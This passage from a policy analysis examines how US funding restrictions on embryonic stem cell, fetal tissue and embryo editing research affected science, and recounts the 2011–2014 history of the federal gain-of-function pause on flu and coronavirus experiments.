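| Löser and colleagues | 1,716 using the cells, 2007–2011 | 41.6% | Not compared |
| Moon and Cho | 993 found by keyword, 1998–2008 | 30.2% | Fell from 47.4% to 34.4% |
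| Vakili and colleagues | 1,847 from all stem cell papers, 1999–2010 | 34% | 34% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the different years each group covered. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells from the first five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2% of their total. Even if Americans had written none of those papers, the American share for the whole period would hardly have changed. Vakili and colleagues accept that American research lagged at first, so their result is compatible with a large early gap that later closed.

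They also credited a paper to every country where one of its authors worked, as did Moon and Cho. If an American scientist sent the forbidden part of a project to a colleague in Israel and was named as an author, the paper counted as American research. That is a reasonable way to measure whether American scientists stayed active, but it hides how much of the work moved abroad.

Löser and colleagues say their data "clearly refutes" a decline. But a steady share from 2002 onwards doesn't rule out that the share fell in 2001, or that it would have been higher without the policy. Their own figures give some reason to think it would have been higher. In 2011, American groups wrote 40.7% of the papers using embryonic stem cells but 48.6% of those on induced pluripotent stem cells, which come from adult cells rather than embryos and faced almost no regulation. But American groups had a head start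 with induced cells, which could account for the difference.

The early figures are harder to reconcile. Furman and colleagues found the deepest shortfall in 2003, when American output was 40% of the expected level. Löser and colleagues counted 31 papers worldwide that year, 14 of them American. If those 14 were 40% of the expected number, Americans would otherwise have written 35, about two-thirds of the world's total. That is possible, but the American share of RNA interference research was never close to that. The shortfall was probably much smaller among the few laboratories that worked with the cells than in the wider research that cited their work. Scientists who had not yet entered the field may have stayed out, or the count of citing papers may be less reliable.

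Owen-Smith and McCormick looked for signs that Americans were staying out of the field and found none. Of the 24 institutions that published their first paper using the cells in 2003, 11 were American, as were 21 of the 50 newcomers in 2004. They still warned of a growing gap, because from 2002 laboratories in the rest of the world published significantly more papers than American ones. But they compared one country with all the others combined and had no second field as a benchmark, so the gap does not show that the policy held Americans back. American papers also appeared in more influential journals on average.

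### The work that needed new lines

The rule applied only to newer lines, so its direct effect should have been greatest in research that needed them, but little of the early research did. Of the 132 papers Owen-Smith and McCormick counted, two-thirds used cells from Wisconsin, where Thomson worked and which supplied approved lines. Only 19 used or described unapproved lines. Scientists may have chosen approved lines because of the rule, but foreign scientists could use any line, and many chose Wisconsin's too. Löser and colleagues attribute this to cumulative advantage, in which scientists prefer lines that others have already studied.

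Moon and Cho sorted the research by purpose. The American share of research on deriving new lines fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 13.9% in 2002–2005. Over the same period, the American share rose from 25% to 31.6% in research on how the cells specialise and from 25% to 32.7% in research on medical uses. China and Britain, where scientists could derive new lines, each increased their share of derivation research by 16.7 percentage points.

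This looks like a direct effect on the work that the rule restricted, with little chilling of other research, but the numbers are very small. The percentages and the reported significance test fit an American count of two out of eight in the first period and five out of 36 in the second. The 2001 rule also can't have cut off federal money for derivation, because the Dickey–Wicker Amendment had already done so. Instead, it made new lines less useful to other American scientists, who could no longer expect to study them with NIH grants. American laboratories therefore had less reason to make new lines, as Bush intended.

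Scientists elsewhere kept making stem cell lines. Owen-Smith and McCormick found 44 unapproved lines in research published by the end of 2004, and by 2011 Löser and colleagues had nearly 1,600 lines in their database. Like the earlier limits, the rule withheld public money but did not stop scientists from destroying embryos.

### Private donors and state bonds

Geron, a biotechnology company, had paid for Thomson's original work and continued to support him in Wisconsin. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Cornell, Johns Hopkins, Stanford and several other institutions each received pledges of more than $10 million. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly matched federal funding in the years after the rule, though precise figures do not exist. Private funding probably explains why the leading universities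 recovered and others did not, since a rich university could find a donor and build a second laboratory. The money also took time to reach researchers, and Harvard's institute paid out only about $1.8 million in grants in 2005.

California made the largest public commitment. In November 2004 its voters passed Proposition 71, which allowed the state to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research and created an agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, to spend it. Opponents sued, and their lawsuits were still blocking the money in 2006, according to Capitol Weekly. New Jersey became the first state to pay for research projects, in December 2005. By 2007 the states together were providing $250 million for research on human embryonic stem cells, far more than the $88 million that NIH spent in 2008.

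The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that Bush's policy increased stem cell funding and research worldwide by mobilising states, companies and philanthropists. The argument is plausible for funding, at least in the later years. States would have had much less reason to borrow for research that NIH was already funding, and California's programme alone was larger than anything NIH had planned. The argument is weaker for research output, because no study found that Americans published more than they would have without the policy.

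State money arrived too late to start the recovery, because American output began to catch up in 2004, before any state had paid for a project. Vakili and colleagues link the end of the American lag to state funds available from 2005, but when they grouped states by whether and when they had funded the research, publication trends stayed similar until about 2007. After that, output rose steeply in the states that had paid early and fell in those that never paid. California eventually accounted for 30% of American papers and Massachusetts for 12%. Both were already strong in biology, which is partly why they had programmes, but the timing of the divergence between states suggests that the money mattered too.

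### Foreign laboratories

Britain, Israel and Singapore allowed scientists to derive new lines and gave them public money. By 2006 Israel's share of papers citing Thomson's work was 6.5 times its share of comparable biology, and Singapore's was 8.8 times. Israeli and Singaporean scientists had worked in the field from the start, so these shares are not good evidence that American research moved abroad. The Israeli scientist Joseph Itskovitz-Eldor co-wrote Thomson's 1998 paper, and four of the 16 founding papers in Furman and colleagues' sample had Israeli corresponding authors. Few countries radically changed their own rules in response to Bush's.

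The evidence linking foreign research growth to American policy is better for China, India and Brazil. Several people working on regenerative medicine there told a researcher that they saw the field as a strategic choice because the United States and other countries were reluctant to pursue it. Vakili and colleagues quote these interviews to explain why foreign research accelerated. But this would be new research that American policy encouraged, rather than American projects displaced to other countries.

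International collaboration is the clearest sign of displacement. Almost 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author. From 2002 to 2010, Americans in this field collaborated with scientists in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive countries. The ratio was only 1.5 for other stem cells and RNA interference. International collaboration was growing in every field, but that would not explain why embryonic stem cell scientists so strongly preferred permissive countries. Restrictive countries had fewer experts, which may explain some of the preference.

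### Job offers and emigration

Many Americans worried that their scientists would emigrate. Levine tested this in a survey, published in 2006, of 378 stem cell researchers and 1,029 other medical researchers. The stem cell researchers were 1.6 times as likely as the others to have received a job offer in the past year and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. According to passages from the paper in California Stem Cell Report (2006), the offers came disproportionately from states and countries with permissive policies.

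The survey can't show a brain drain. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* points out that a job offer may not lead to a move, and quotes the paper's warning that respondents reported too few foreign offers for firm conclusions. Stem cell research was also fashionable, and universities compete for scientists in any fashionable field. A comparison with researchers in RNA interference would have helped separate the effect of politics from the effect of demand.

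Levine's later work on preferences gives policy a larger role. *Policy considerations for states supporting stem cell research* (2008) found that stem cell scientists were fairly mobile, especially where state rules were restrictive, and that they strongly preferred permissive states. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive rules also predicted which countries scientists would like to work in. China was a partial exception because it appealed to American scientists in every biomedical field, mostly to members of the Chinese diaspora. A scientist who moved there after 2001 may well have had reasons unrelated to embryo research policy.

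Places with permissive laws also tended to have new money. California's $3 billion in funding, its laws or its universities might have attracted the scientists who said they would like to work there, and a survey of preferences can't fully separate these. Thomson stayed in Wisconsin, which had private funding and his cell lines, and Gage was still in San Diego when he told The Scientist that he was cutting back. For a scientist with a laboratory, staff and a family, finding a foreign collaborator was much easier than emigrating.

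### Whether the limits hastened induced stem cells

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells. In November 2007 his group and Thomson's each reported doing the same with human cells. According to The New Atlantis, Bush intended his policy partly to encourage such alternatives. If the policy did encourage them, it had a benefit that a count of missing embryonic stem cell papers leaves out.

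There is good evidence that the Bush administration intended to encourage ways of obtaining similar cells without destroying embryos. The President's Council on Bioethics, which Bush set up in 2001, published a paper on four such methods in May 2005, and in June 2007 Bush ordered NIH to expand its funding for this research. But the order came only five months before the human results, so it could hardly have funded them, and the mouse results were already public when he issued it.

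The first success also came from Japan, where American funding rules did not apply. Japan had its own restrictions, and Levine mentions reports that bureaucracy was holding back embryonic stem cell research there. Restrictions in general may have pushed scientists towards alternatives, but that would not show that Bush's rule did. Scientists also had medical reasons to want the new cells, since doctors could in principle make them from a patient's own tissue.

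The figures from Löser and colleagues can support either view. American groups wrote 66.7% of the papers on human induced cells in 2008, a much larger share than they had of embryonic stem cell research. One of the two groups that had made the first human induced cells was also American. The rule may have pushed Americans into the substitute, or they may simply have done well in a new field that NIH could fund freely.

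Of the 512 papers on human induced cells published by the end of 2011, 392 also used human embryonic stem cells. In 218 of those, scientists used the embryonic cells only for comparison, for example to check that a new induced line could become any type of cell. That check depended on earlier research on embryos. If limits on embryonic stem cells had slowed that research much, they might have delayed induced cells as well. The rule may have drawn some scientists towards induced cells, but nobody has shown that the discovery came sooner because of it.

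### The 2009 order and Sherley v. Sebelius

President Barack Obama revoked the rule on 9 March 2009. Under the guidelines NIH adopted that July, federally funded scientists could use lines of any age if those lines came from embryos left over from fertility treatment and the donors had consented without payment. The Dickey–Wicker Amendment still barred federal money for deriving the lines. NIH approved the first 13 lines in December, and the list later grew to 136.

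In August 2009 a group that included two adult stem cell researchers, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, sued to stop the new policy. They argued that its guidelines violated the Dickey–Wicker Amendment. Judge Royce Lamberth, of the federal district court in Washington, dismissed the case that October because he thought none of the plaintiffs had suffered a harm that entitled them to sue. In June 2010 an appeals court ruled that the two scientists could sue because they now faced more competition for NIH money, and it sent the case back to Lamberth.

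On 23 August 2010 Lamberth ordered the government to stop funding embryonic stem cell research while the case continued. He rejected Harriet Rabb's 1999 distinction between making the cells and using them. He wrote that deriving the cells was "an integral step" in the research, so a grant to study them was a grant for research that destroyed an embryo. The ruling was stricter than Bush's policy because it barred funding even for the lines he had approved. Doug Melton of the Harvard Stem Cell Institute said in Scientific American's *A 1996 Federal Budget Amendment Darkens the Future* that such a ruling "never ever occurred to me as a possibility".

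The appeals court suspended the order on 9 September, 17 days after Lamberth issued it, and overturned it in April 2011 by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Congress had renewed the amendment every year knowing that NIH funded this research, and so had accepted Rabb's reading. Drug Discovery News' *Embryonic stem cell research* reported that Lamberth followed that reasoning and dismissed the lawsuit that summer.

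Levine surveyed stem cell scientists while the case was still open, and California Healthline's *Survey* gives the results for 370 of them. Fifty (14%) were delaying plans for embryonic stem cell research, 34 (9%) were moving away from it and 44 (12%) said that the uncertainty was impeding their work. According to the summary of *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research* (2011), the uncertainty also affected scientists who did not use embryonic cells. Many laboratories used several kinds of stem cell, so a threat to grants for one kind could have disrupted plans for the others.

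When research stopped for lack of a grant during the 17 days, that was a direct effect of the order. Once the appeals court had suspended the order, NIH could fund the work again, and scientists who still put it off were responding to what a court might do next. Those delays are probably the best evidence of a chilling effect in the stem cell case, but the evidence is only what scientists said they were doing or planning, and the published figures do not show how many carried on after April 2011. The scientists were also worried about losing their funding in court, which is different from worrying about public disapproval, though the lawsuit grew out of that disapproval.

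The uncertainty also put private funding at some risk. Michael Werner, who directed an industry group for regenerative medicine, said that investors treated NIH's support as a sign of whether the technology was worth backing. State programmes seem to have protected researchers better. Levine (2013) found that scientists in states with their own stem cell funding were substantially less likely to say that federal uncertainty was affecting their research plans. This held across the whole sample, including people who worked on less controversial cells. The HIV researchers Kempner interviewed had no comparable funder when Congress attacked their grants.

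## Embryo and stem cell research since 2009

After Obama's 2009 order, the Dickey–Wicker Amendment still barred federal funding for most research on embryos themselves. NIH could pay a scientist to turn embryonic stem cells into nerve cells, but not to test whether gene editing harms an embryo.

Gene editing became much easier after 2012, when scientists turned a bacterial defence system called CRISPR into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point. In April 2015 a Chinese team reported using it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. NIH's director, Francis Collins, responded that the agency would not fund gene editing in embryos, citing the Dickey–Wicker Amendment as one reason.

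American scientists could still do this work with other money. In 2017 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group at Oregon Health & Science University reported an experiment on embryos made with sperm from a man who carried a mutation that causes heart disease. Without editing, about half of the embryos should have been free of the mutation. When the group injected CRISPR together with the sperm, 42 of 58 embryos (72%) were free of it. The university paid for the work in Oregon, while private foundations and a South Korean government institute supported collaborators elsewhere.

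Other scientists soon questioned whether the embryos had repaired the mutation or had lost a stretch of DNA that the tests missed. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University found that cutting a gene in a human embryo often made the embryo lose part or all of a chromosome. That is a serious warning about the safety of embryo editing, yet Dickey–Wicker kept federal money out of Egli's embryo experiments just as it did out of Mitalipov's. The amendment has no exemption for protective research. Nobody seems to have estimated how many such experiments NIH would otherwise have funded.

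### The 2015 rider

In December 2015 Congress added another rider, this time to the part of the annual spending law that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical trials. A company that wants to test a new drug or biological product on people normally applies to the FDA and may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application for research that deliberately gives a human embryo a heritable genetic change. Such an application is treated as never received, so the 30-day period never starts.

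Dickey–Wicker limits only funding, so a scientist who finds a private donor can carry on. Under the 2015 rider, a private donor does not help, because starting such a trial without going through the FDA is illegal regardless of who pays. But the rider does not cover laboratory research. Mitalipov's experiment was lawful, and would have become unlawful only if he had tried to start a pregnancy with one of the embryos. Press reports often miss this distinction and call embryo editing illegal in the United States. USC's *Build-A-Baby* states more exactly that the FDA cannot review trials involving it.

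The rider also prevents the FDA from rejecting a trial as unsafe, since the agency cannot respond to an application whether its evidence is excellent or nonexistent. People who think nobody should alter a child's descendants lose nothing by this, because better evidence would not change their answer. But the arrangement is strange for people whose objection is that the technique is not yet safe, because the agency cannot tell a company what proof of safety it would want. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the rider out of a draft bill, but the full committee put it back within weeks, and Congress has kept renewing it.

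### Treatment and editing abroad

The rider also covers mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Some mutations in that DNA cause fatal disease. Doctors can keep a child from inheriting these mutations by moving the mother's main DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria.

John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, did this for a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to such a disease. His team made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico. Their son was born in April 2016, so the transfer took place in the summer of 2015, some months before the rider existed. The rider therefore can't be the reason Zhang went to Mexico. The FDA already required its permission for such a procedure, which he did not have, and the rider later removed any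 chance of getting it. In August 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique. Clinics in Ukraine and Greece have since used versions of it to treat infertility.

Britain legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015 and licenses each case. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births and said they were following the children's health. The parents of the boy conceived in Mexico declined further tests of his mitochondria unless he needed them medically. One family's choice is weak evidence, but other doctors will usually learn less from a treatment carried out abroad to avoid a regulator than from one in a supervised programme.

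Companies that want to edit embryos now seem to be looking abroad too. *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that Preventive, a small San Francisco company, had been working in secret towards the birth of a genetically engineered baby. Its backers include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. According to Business Standard's summary of the investigation (2025), Preventive had raised about $30 million and was considering locations such as the United Arab Emirates. Katherine Long, one of the reporters, told KQED that embryo editing is legal there.

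Preventive disputes part of this. According to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*, it told reporters it was doing only pre-clinical research. It has also promised not to start human trials until it has established that the method is safe. Both accounts could be true, because a company can do only laboratory work now while looking for a country that would allow a trial later. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says the aim is to prevent hereditary disease. He has also written that editing might one day cost as little as $2,000 to $5,000 per cycle, which suggests he expects many customers.

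Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) describes a second Californian company, Bootstrap Bio, that was raising money to edit embryos, either to remove inherited diseases or to enhance desirable traits.

These reports describe plans and fundraising, so they are evidence that displacement is intended, not that treatment has already moved. They also suggest that stigma deters some people much more than others. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui was condemned worldwide after announcing the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and he later went to prison for three years. Wealthy investors have still funded embryo editing since then. University scientists have more to lose because they depend on grants and their colleagues' good opinion, so stigma may leave the field to people who care less about others' disapproval.

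### The decisions of January 2026

On 22 January 2026 NIH stopped funding research with human fetal tissue from elective abortions. Scientists had used such tissue to study HIV, joint repair and early human development, among other things. Dickey–Wicker does not apply to this tissue because it comes from a fetus that is already dead.

Ropes & Gray's *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026), a law firm's guide for institutions, explains that the funding ban covers NIH's own laboratories as well as outside grants. Scientists with current grants may move the money to other work within the same project. They may still use tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths, but Scientific American's *NIH ends fetal tissue research* reports that these sources do not work well for research. HHS told its other divisions to follow the ban.

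The first Trump administration had not gone this far. In June 2019 it ended the use of this tissue in NIH's own laboratories and required an ethics board to review outside proposals. The Biden administration lifted those limits in April 2021. Fierce Biotech's *NIH imposes full ban of aborted fetal tissue in research* reports that in September 2025, before the 2026 announcement, NIH decided not to renew 17 projects that White Coat Waste, an animal rights group, had identified.

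NIH's justification also changed. The 2019 limits were explicitly about the dignity of human life. In *NIH Announces Shift Away from Human Fetal Tissue Research to Accelerate Biomedical Innovation* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya gave the agency's reasons as falling use of the tissue, better alternatives and the careful use of public money. But HHS's *Statement Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026) still mentions the dignity of human life, and Bhattacharya himself told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that about half the population finds the products of this research ethically unacceptable. Mitchell's *The Real Reasons Why NIH Is Ending the Use of Aborted Baby Bodies for Research* quotes him predicting that a later director who wanted to reverse the policy would have to argue against "neutral principles" and would struggle to do so.

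The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) objected that NIH had not consulted anyone or warned researchers whose projects had already passed scientific review. The society supports investment in alternatives to fetal tissue but argues that they cannot yet replace it for some research questions.

A day later NIH stopped considering new embryonic stem cell lines for its registry, the list of lines that federally funded scientists may use, and asked the public how far other cells could replace embryonic stem cells. NIH (2026) noted that scientists were submitting fewer lines and that it had approved the last one in December 2023. Scientists can still use the 503 lines already on the registry, more than 200 of which carry mutations associated with diseases.

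Like Bush's 2001 rule, the 2026 pause fixes the supply of eligible lines at a set date, but Bush's rule left scientists with fewer lines, about 22. The pause therefore probably has little immediate effect, except on scientists who need a line with a mutation the registry lacks. Scientists may worry more about what the review will recommend. NIH asked which research would be impossible without embryonic stem cells, and said in its press release that the goal was to identify work that no longer needs them.

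ISSCR replied on 24 April, the last day for comments. It argued that induced stem cells do not replace embryonic ones, because scientists check induced cells against embryonic cells. It also pointed to late-stage trials of treatments made from embryonic cells for Parkinson's disease, type 1 diabetes and a form of epilepsy, and asked NIH to lift the pause. Many of the society's nearly 5,000 members do work that depends on the outcome, but the trials exist, and Löser and colleagues' counts showed that researchers do rely on embryonic cells for comparison.

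Others wanted NIH to go further. In a comment published in Kheriaty's *On Embryo-Destructive Research*, he and the law professor Carter Snead argued that federal money should go to ethically acceptable stem cell research with proven clinical uses. In early September 2026 NIH's policy office still described the review as under way, and the agency does not seem to have announced a decision since.

### Why fetal tissue spending fell

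NIH defended its fetal tissue decision partly by noting that the research had been declining since 2019, the year the government restricted it. If the restriction caused the decline, NIH was using the effect of an earlier limit to justify a new one.

| Fiscal year | NIH's estimate of its spending on projects using human fetal tissue |
|---|---|
| 2008 | $40 million |
| 2016 | $103 million |
| 2017 | $98 million |
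| 2018 | $115 million |
| 2024 | $53 million |

The 2008 figure comes from The Patriot Post's *Funding of Aborted Baby Parts Research Up Under GOP* (2018), a partisan article that quotes NIH's data. The figures for 2016 to 2018 come from the same data through the Charlotte Lozier Institute's *A Policy and Funding Evaluation Of Human Fetal Tissue Research*, an analysis by an anti-abortion group. The $53 million figure, for 77 projects, comes from Scientific American, which dates the spending to 2025, but NIH assigns those projects to fiscal 2024.

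Spending fell by 54% in six years, before adjusting for inflation, although the limits were in force for less than two of those years. The limits may have had a chilling effect that continued after they ended. Jerome Zack, who studies immunology at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Scientific American that NIH was supporting fewer projects because of the earlier restrictions.

Part of the fall could still be a delayed direct effect. The 2019 rule applied only when a scientist sought a new grant or a renewal. The Charlotte Lozier Institute found 144 projects outside NIH in fiscal 2019, of which 35 were due to end in 2020 and 52 in 2021. NIH's most common type of grant lasts three to five years. If a scientist failed to renew one in 2020, recorded funding would still have been lower in 2023, and perhaps in 2025.

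The proposals known to have been affected by the rule were too few to explain the whole fall. The ethics board met in July 2020 to consider 14 proposals that had done well in scientific review, and it advised the government to withhold money from 13. At the 2024 average of about $690,000 per project, those 13 would have cost about $9 million a year, or a seventh of the $62 million fall. Ending the work in NIH's own laboratories accounts for some of the rest, and other proposals may have stalled waiting for a board. But after April 2021 scientists could apply again under the old rules, and most would have had time to win a grant by 2024.

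They also had good reason not to try. A scientist who planned a five-year project in 2022 could expect a presidential election halfway through it, and the last two changes of president had each brought a change in the rules. The decision in September 2025 to drop 17 projects showed that this worry was justified. Scientists who held back for this reason would have feared losing money more than disapproval, as in the delays during the Sherley lawsuit. Some laboratories may also have lost trained staff or suppliers during the restrictions and been unable to start again, which would be lasting damage not caused by fear.

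NIH's preferred explanation is that researchers developed alternatives. They can now grow organoids, small clusters of cells that imitate an organ, and build chips lined with living tissue. More than half of the projects in 2019 concerned HIV, and many of those used mice implanted with fetal liver and thymus to give them a human immune system. A good substitute for those mice could therefore have cut the total substantially. Zack says some of the work has no good alternatives, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Government policy also helped produce the substitutes, since NIH offered up to $20 million for them in December 2018.

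Embryonic stem cells offer a comparison. Induced stem cells are an alternative to them too, and NIH has funded induced cells more heavily every year, but nobody restricted research on approved embryonic lines between 2019 and 2025. NIH says its support for embryonic stem cell research has roughly levelled off since 2019. If better substitutes alone explained the fall in fetal tissue research, spending on embryonic cells would probably have fallen too. The comparison is loose, because an approved cell line keeps growing in the laboratory while a scientist who uses fetal tissue needs a continuing supply.

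That supply may have shrunk. *Regulation of Human Fetal Tissue Research in the United States*, from the Christian bioethics centre CBHD, counts at least 17 states that limit research on tissue from abortions or payments for that tissue. After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, many states banned nearly all abortions. The bans probably had little effect on the total, because few of the laboratories were in those states. Texas, Tennessee, Missouri and Wisconsin, where abortions nearly stopped that summer, had only eight of the projects in the institute's 2019 list, while the University of California, Los Angeles, alone had 12.

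Some of the decline may not have happened. As with minority health research, the label depends on the wording of each award, and NIH's *Estimates of Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2020) describes the category totals as best estimates. Scientists who saw activists and officials looking for fetal tissue projects had a motive to relabel theirs. The category also counts a whole grant even if only part of it uses the tissue, and it includes work with tissue from miscarriages.

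The restrictions probably reduced this research for years after they ended, since spending had nearly tripled in the decade before them and the closest comparison did not fall. The totals cannot show how much of the reduction was due to scientists' caution, but the number of applications would be better evidence. If scientists sent NIH far fewer fetal tissue proposals after April 2021 than before 2019, and reviewers approved the usual share, then scientists were staying away. If they applied as often as before and were rejected more often, the cause was NIH or its reviewers.

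Other funding does not seem to have filled the gap. Zack told Scientific American that there were no great alternatives, although he works in California, which has the largest state programme. That programme has its own priorities. *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency* (Jensen, 2026) reports that in September the programme rejected a $12 million trial of a treatment for fetuses with a rare genetic disease, although scientific reviewers had scored it 90 out of 100. The programme's staff said that a trial being scientifically compelling was not necessarily reason enough to invest.

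## How the gain-of-function pause came about and what it covered, 2011–2014

Critics of gain-of-function research on viruses feared that one laboratory accident could start a pandemic, whereas opponents of embryo research objected to what it did to embryos. The critics' dispute with virologists began over two studies of H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. These people had probably caught it from birds, and the virus hardly spread between people, but health officials worried that it would evolve to spread more easily.

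*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts how Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta in September 2011 that his team had altered H5N1 so it could pass between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result. The US government had paid for both studies.

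The teams claimed to have shown that H5N1 could gain the ability to spread through the air among mammals, and that a natural H5N1 pandemic was therefore a real possibility. They had also looked for genetic changes associated with this ability so that health officials could watch for them in viruses from birds.

Other scientists were alarmed because laboratories now held the kind of virus that officials feared. It might escape, or someone might use the published details to make a weapon. *Dual-use decision making* puts the death rate from H5N1 in people at 59%. The true rate was probably lower, since mild infections often go unrecorded. Nobody knew whether the altered viruses would spread between people.

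Doubt about whether results in ferrets apply to humans weakens both the case for the experiments and the case against them. At a meeting in 2014, Marcelle Layton, an incoming member of the government's biosecurity board, pointed out that the experiments would have little benefit if their results did not apply to humans. Kawaoka answered that if ferrets were a poor guide to humans, there was no reason to worry about the experiments either.

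### Publication and the researchers' own moratorium

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on legitimate research that someone could misuse. It had no power to stop the two papers, but in December 2011 it advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish them without the details most useful to an attacker. In March 2012 it reviewed revised versions and recommended full publication, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Epstein (2025), who attended the board's 2014 meetings for the Department of Homeland Security, reports these votes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

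Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* reports that by March the board could no longer compromise and had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Francis Collins, then the NIH director, and Anthony Fauci, whose office had funded the research, argued for publication. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, found the public health argument compelling, but on his way home he thought about what might happen if something went wrong. Both papers appeared in full in May and June 2012.

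Flu researchers had meanwhile stopped the work themselves. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium on research that would make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They defended their studies as safe and important but acknowledged the "intense public debate" and wanted time to respond to it. They extended the moratorium to about a year. Three leading flu researchers then argued that some countries had met the conditions for resuming and others were close. In January 2013 the original signatories and one more scientist declared the moratorium over.

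This voluntary stop comes close to a chilling effect, because scientists gave up lawful work that they considered safe after the public reacted badly to it. It was not a direct effect, since no law or funder had required them to stop. It was unusual because the scientists acted openly and together, with a stated scope and end date, whereas the HIV researchers of 2003 had dropped studies privately. It may also have been partly tactical, since a short voluntary stop could make a longer compulsory one less likely.

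The government wrote rules during that year. In February 2013 HHS issued a framework for funding H5N1 studies of this kind, and in August it added H7N9, another bird flu virus that had begun killing people in China. A proposal had to meet seven criteria, which included that the virus could arise in nature, that no safer method could answer the question, and that the researchers could manage the risks. Officials above NIH also had to approve the project.

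### The accidents of 2014

Some scientists thought that much of this research should not go ahead at all. In May 2014, Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Alison Galvani, of Yale, published *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They applied the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of medical research ethics, which they read as allowing scientists to risk human life only if the humanitarian benefit is great enough and they cannot obtain it more safely. They then described other ways to study flu. Some prominent virologists replied that the pair had misread the data on laboratory infections and overstated the danger.

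Within weeks, safety lapses at government laboratories drew public attention to the concerns of Lipsitch's side. In June a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed as many as 75 people to anthrax. On 1 July workers found vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus, about 35 years after laboratories should have destroyed or handed over such samples. Undark gives the number of vials as six, while Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* gives it as 16. Soon afterwards it emerged that CDC had contaminated a mild bird flu virus with H5N1 and sent it out.

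None of these lapses involved gain-of-function research. Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety specialist on the NSABB, worried that the government was targeting this research for mistakes that could happen in any laboratory handling pathogens. He was right that the accidents were not evidence that gain-of-function laboratories were unusually careless. But the defence of the H5N1 studies relied on good containment, and these failures happened at institutions that should have been among the best at it.

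In July about 20 people, most of them academics, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to discuss what to do. Some wanted a moratorium, and others thought that would be too hostile to experiments. They agreed on a statement that scientists should curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. They called themselves the Cambridge Working Group, and hundreds of scientists signed their statement.

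A rival group, Scientists for Science, soon posted its own statement, which also attracted hundreds of signatures. The group's members, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, held that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely, that the work was essential, and that nobody could accurately weigh its risks and benefits because the results were so often unexpected.

The two camps agreed on more than their names suggest. Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who had also served on the NSABB, signed the Cambridge statement but did not support a moratorium. Casadevall and Imperiale (2014) wrote in *Risks and benefits of gain-of-function experiments with pathogens of pandemic potential* that the two statements "share many points of agreement". But the scientists who asked for more scrutiny faced disapproval too, from within their own profession. On a virology podcast that July, Dickson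 Despommier of Columbia University wondered whether the Cambridge group was "McCarthy-like" in its view of science.

### What the pause covered

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced the funding pause, which surprised many researchers. The U.S. Government (2014) said it would release no new money for certain experiments on influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). The pause applied to projects that could be "reasonably" anticipated to make such a virus more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. It covered every federal agency, so a scientist whom NIH turned down could not get funding for the same experiment from the Department of Defense.

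In an FAQ published that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that it had chosen these viruses because they cause serious illness and spread easily by the respiratory route. The pause covered any influenza virus, including seasonal strains, but not Ebola, which was then causing an epidemic in West Africa.

| Research on influenza, SARS or MERS viruses | Position under the pause |
|---|---|
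| New federal funding for an experiment that met the definition | Not available |
| Such an experiment under an existing federal contract | Stopped |
| Such an experiment under an existing federal grant | Voluntary pause |
| Such an experiment with private or other non-federal money | Voluntary pause |
| Testing natural viruses, including flu surveillance | Exempt, unless the work was likely to make a virus more harmful or transmissible |
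| Work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus | Exempt |
| Computer modelling without work on actual viruses | Exempt |

The pause on existing grants was only partly voluntary. In *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), NIH told scientists that it would provide no "new or continuation funding" for work under the pause. NIH usually pays for a long project in yearly instalments, so a scientist who declined to stop could spend the current instalment but could not expect the next one for those experiments. Scientists who stopped work in the first few months formally chose to do so, but the loss of funding would soon have stopped much of that work directly.

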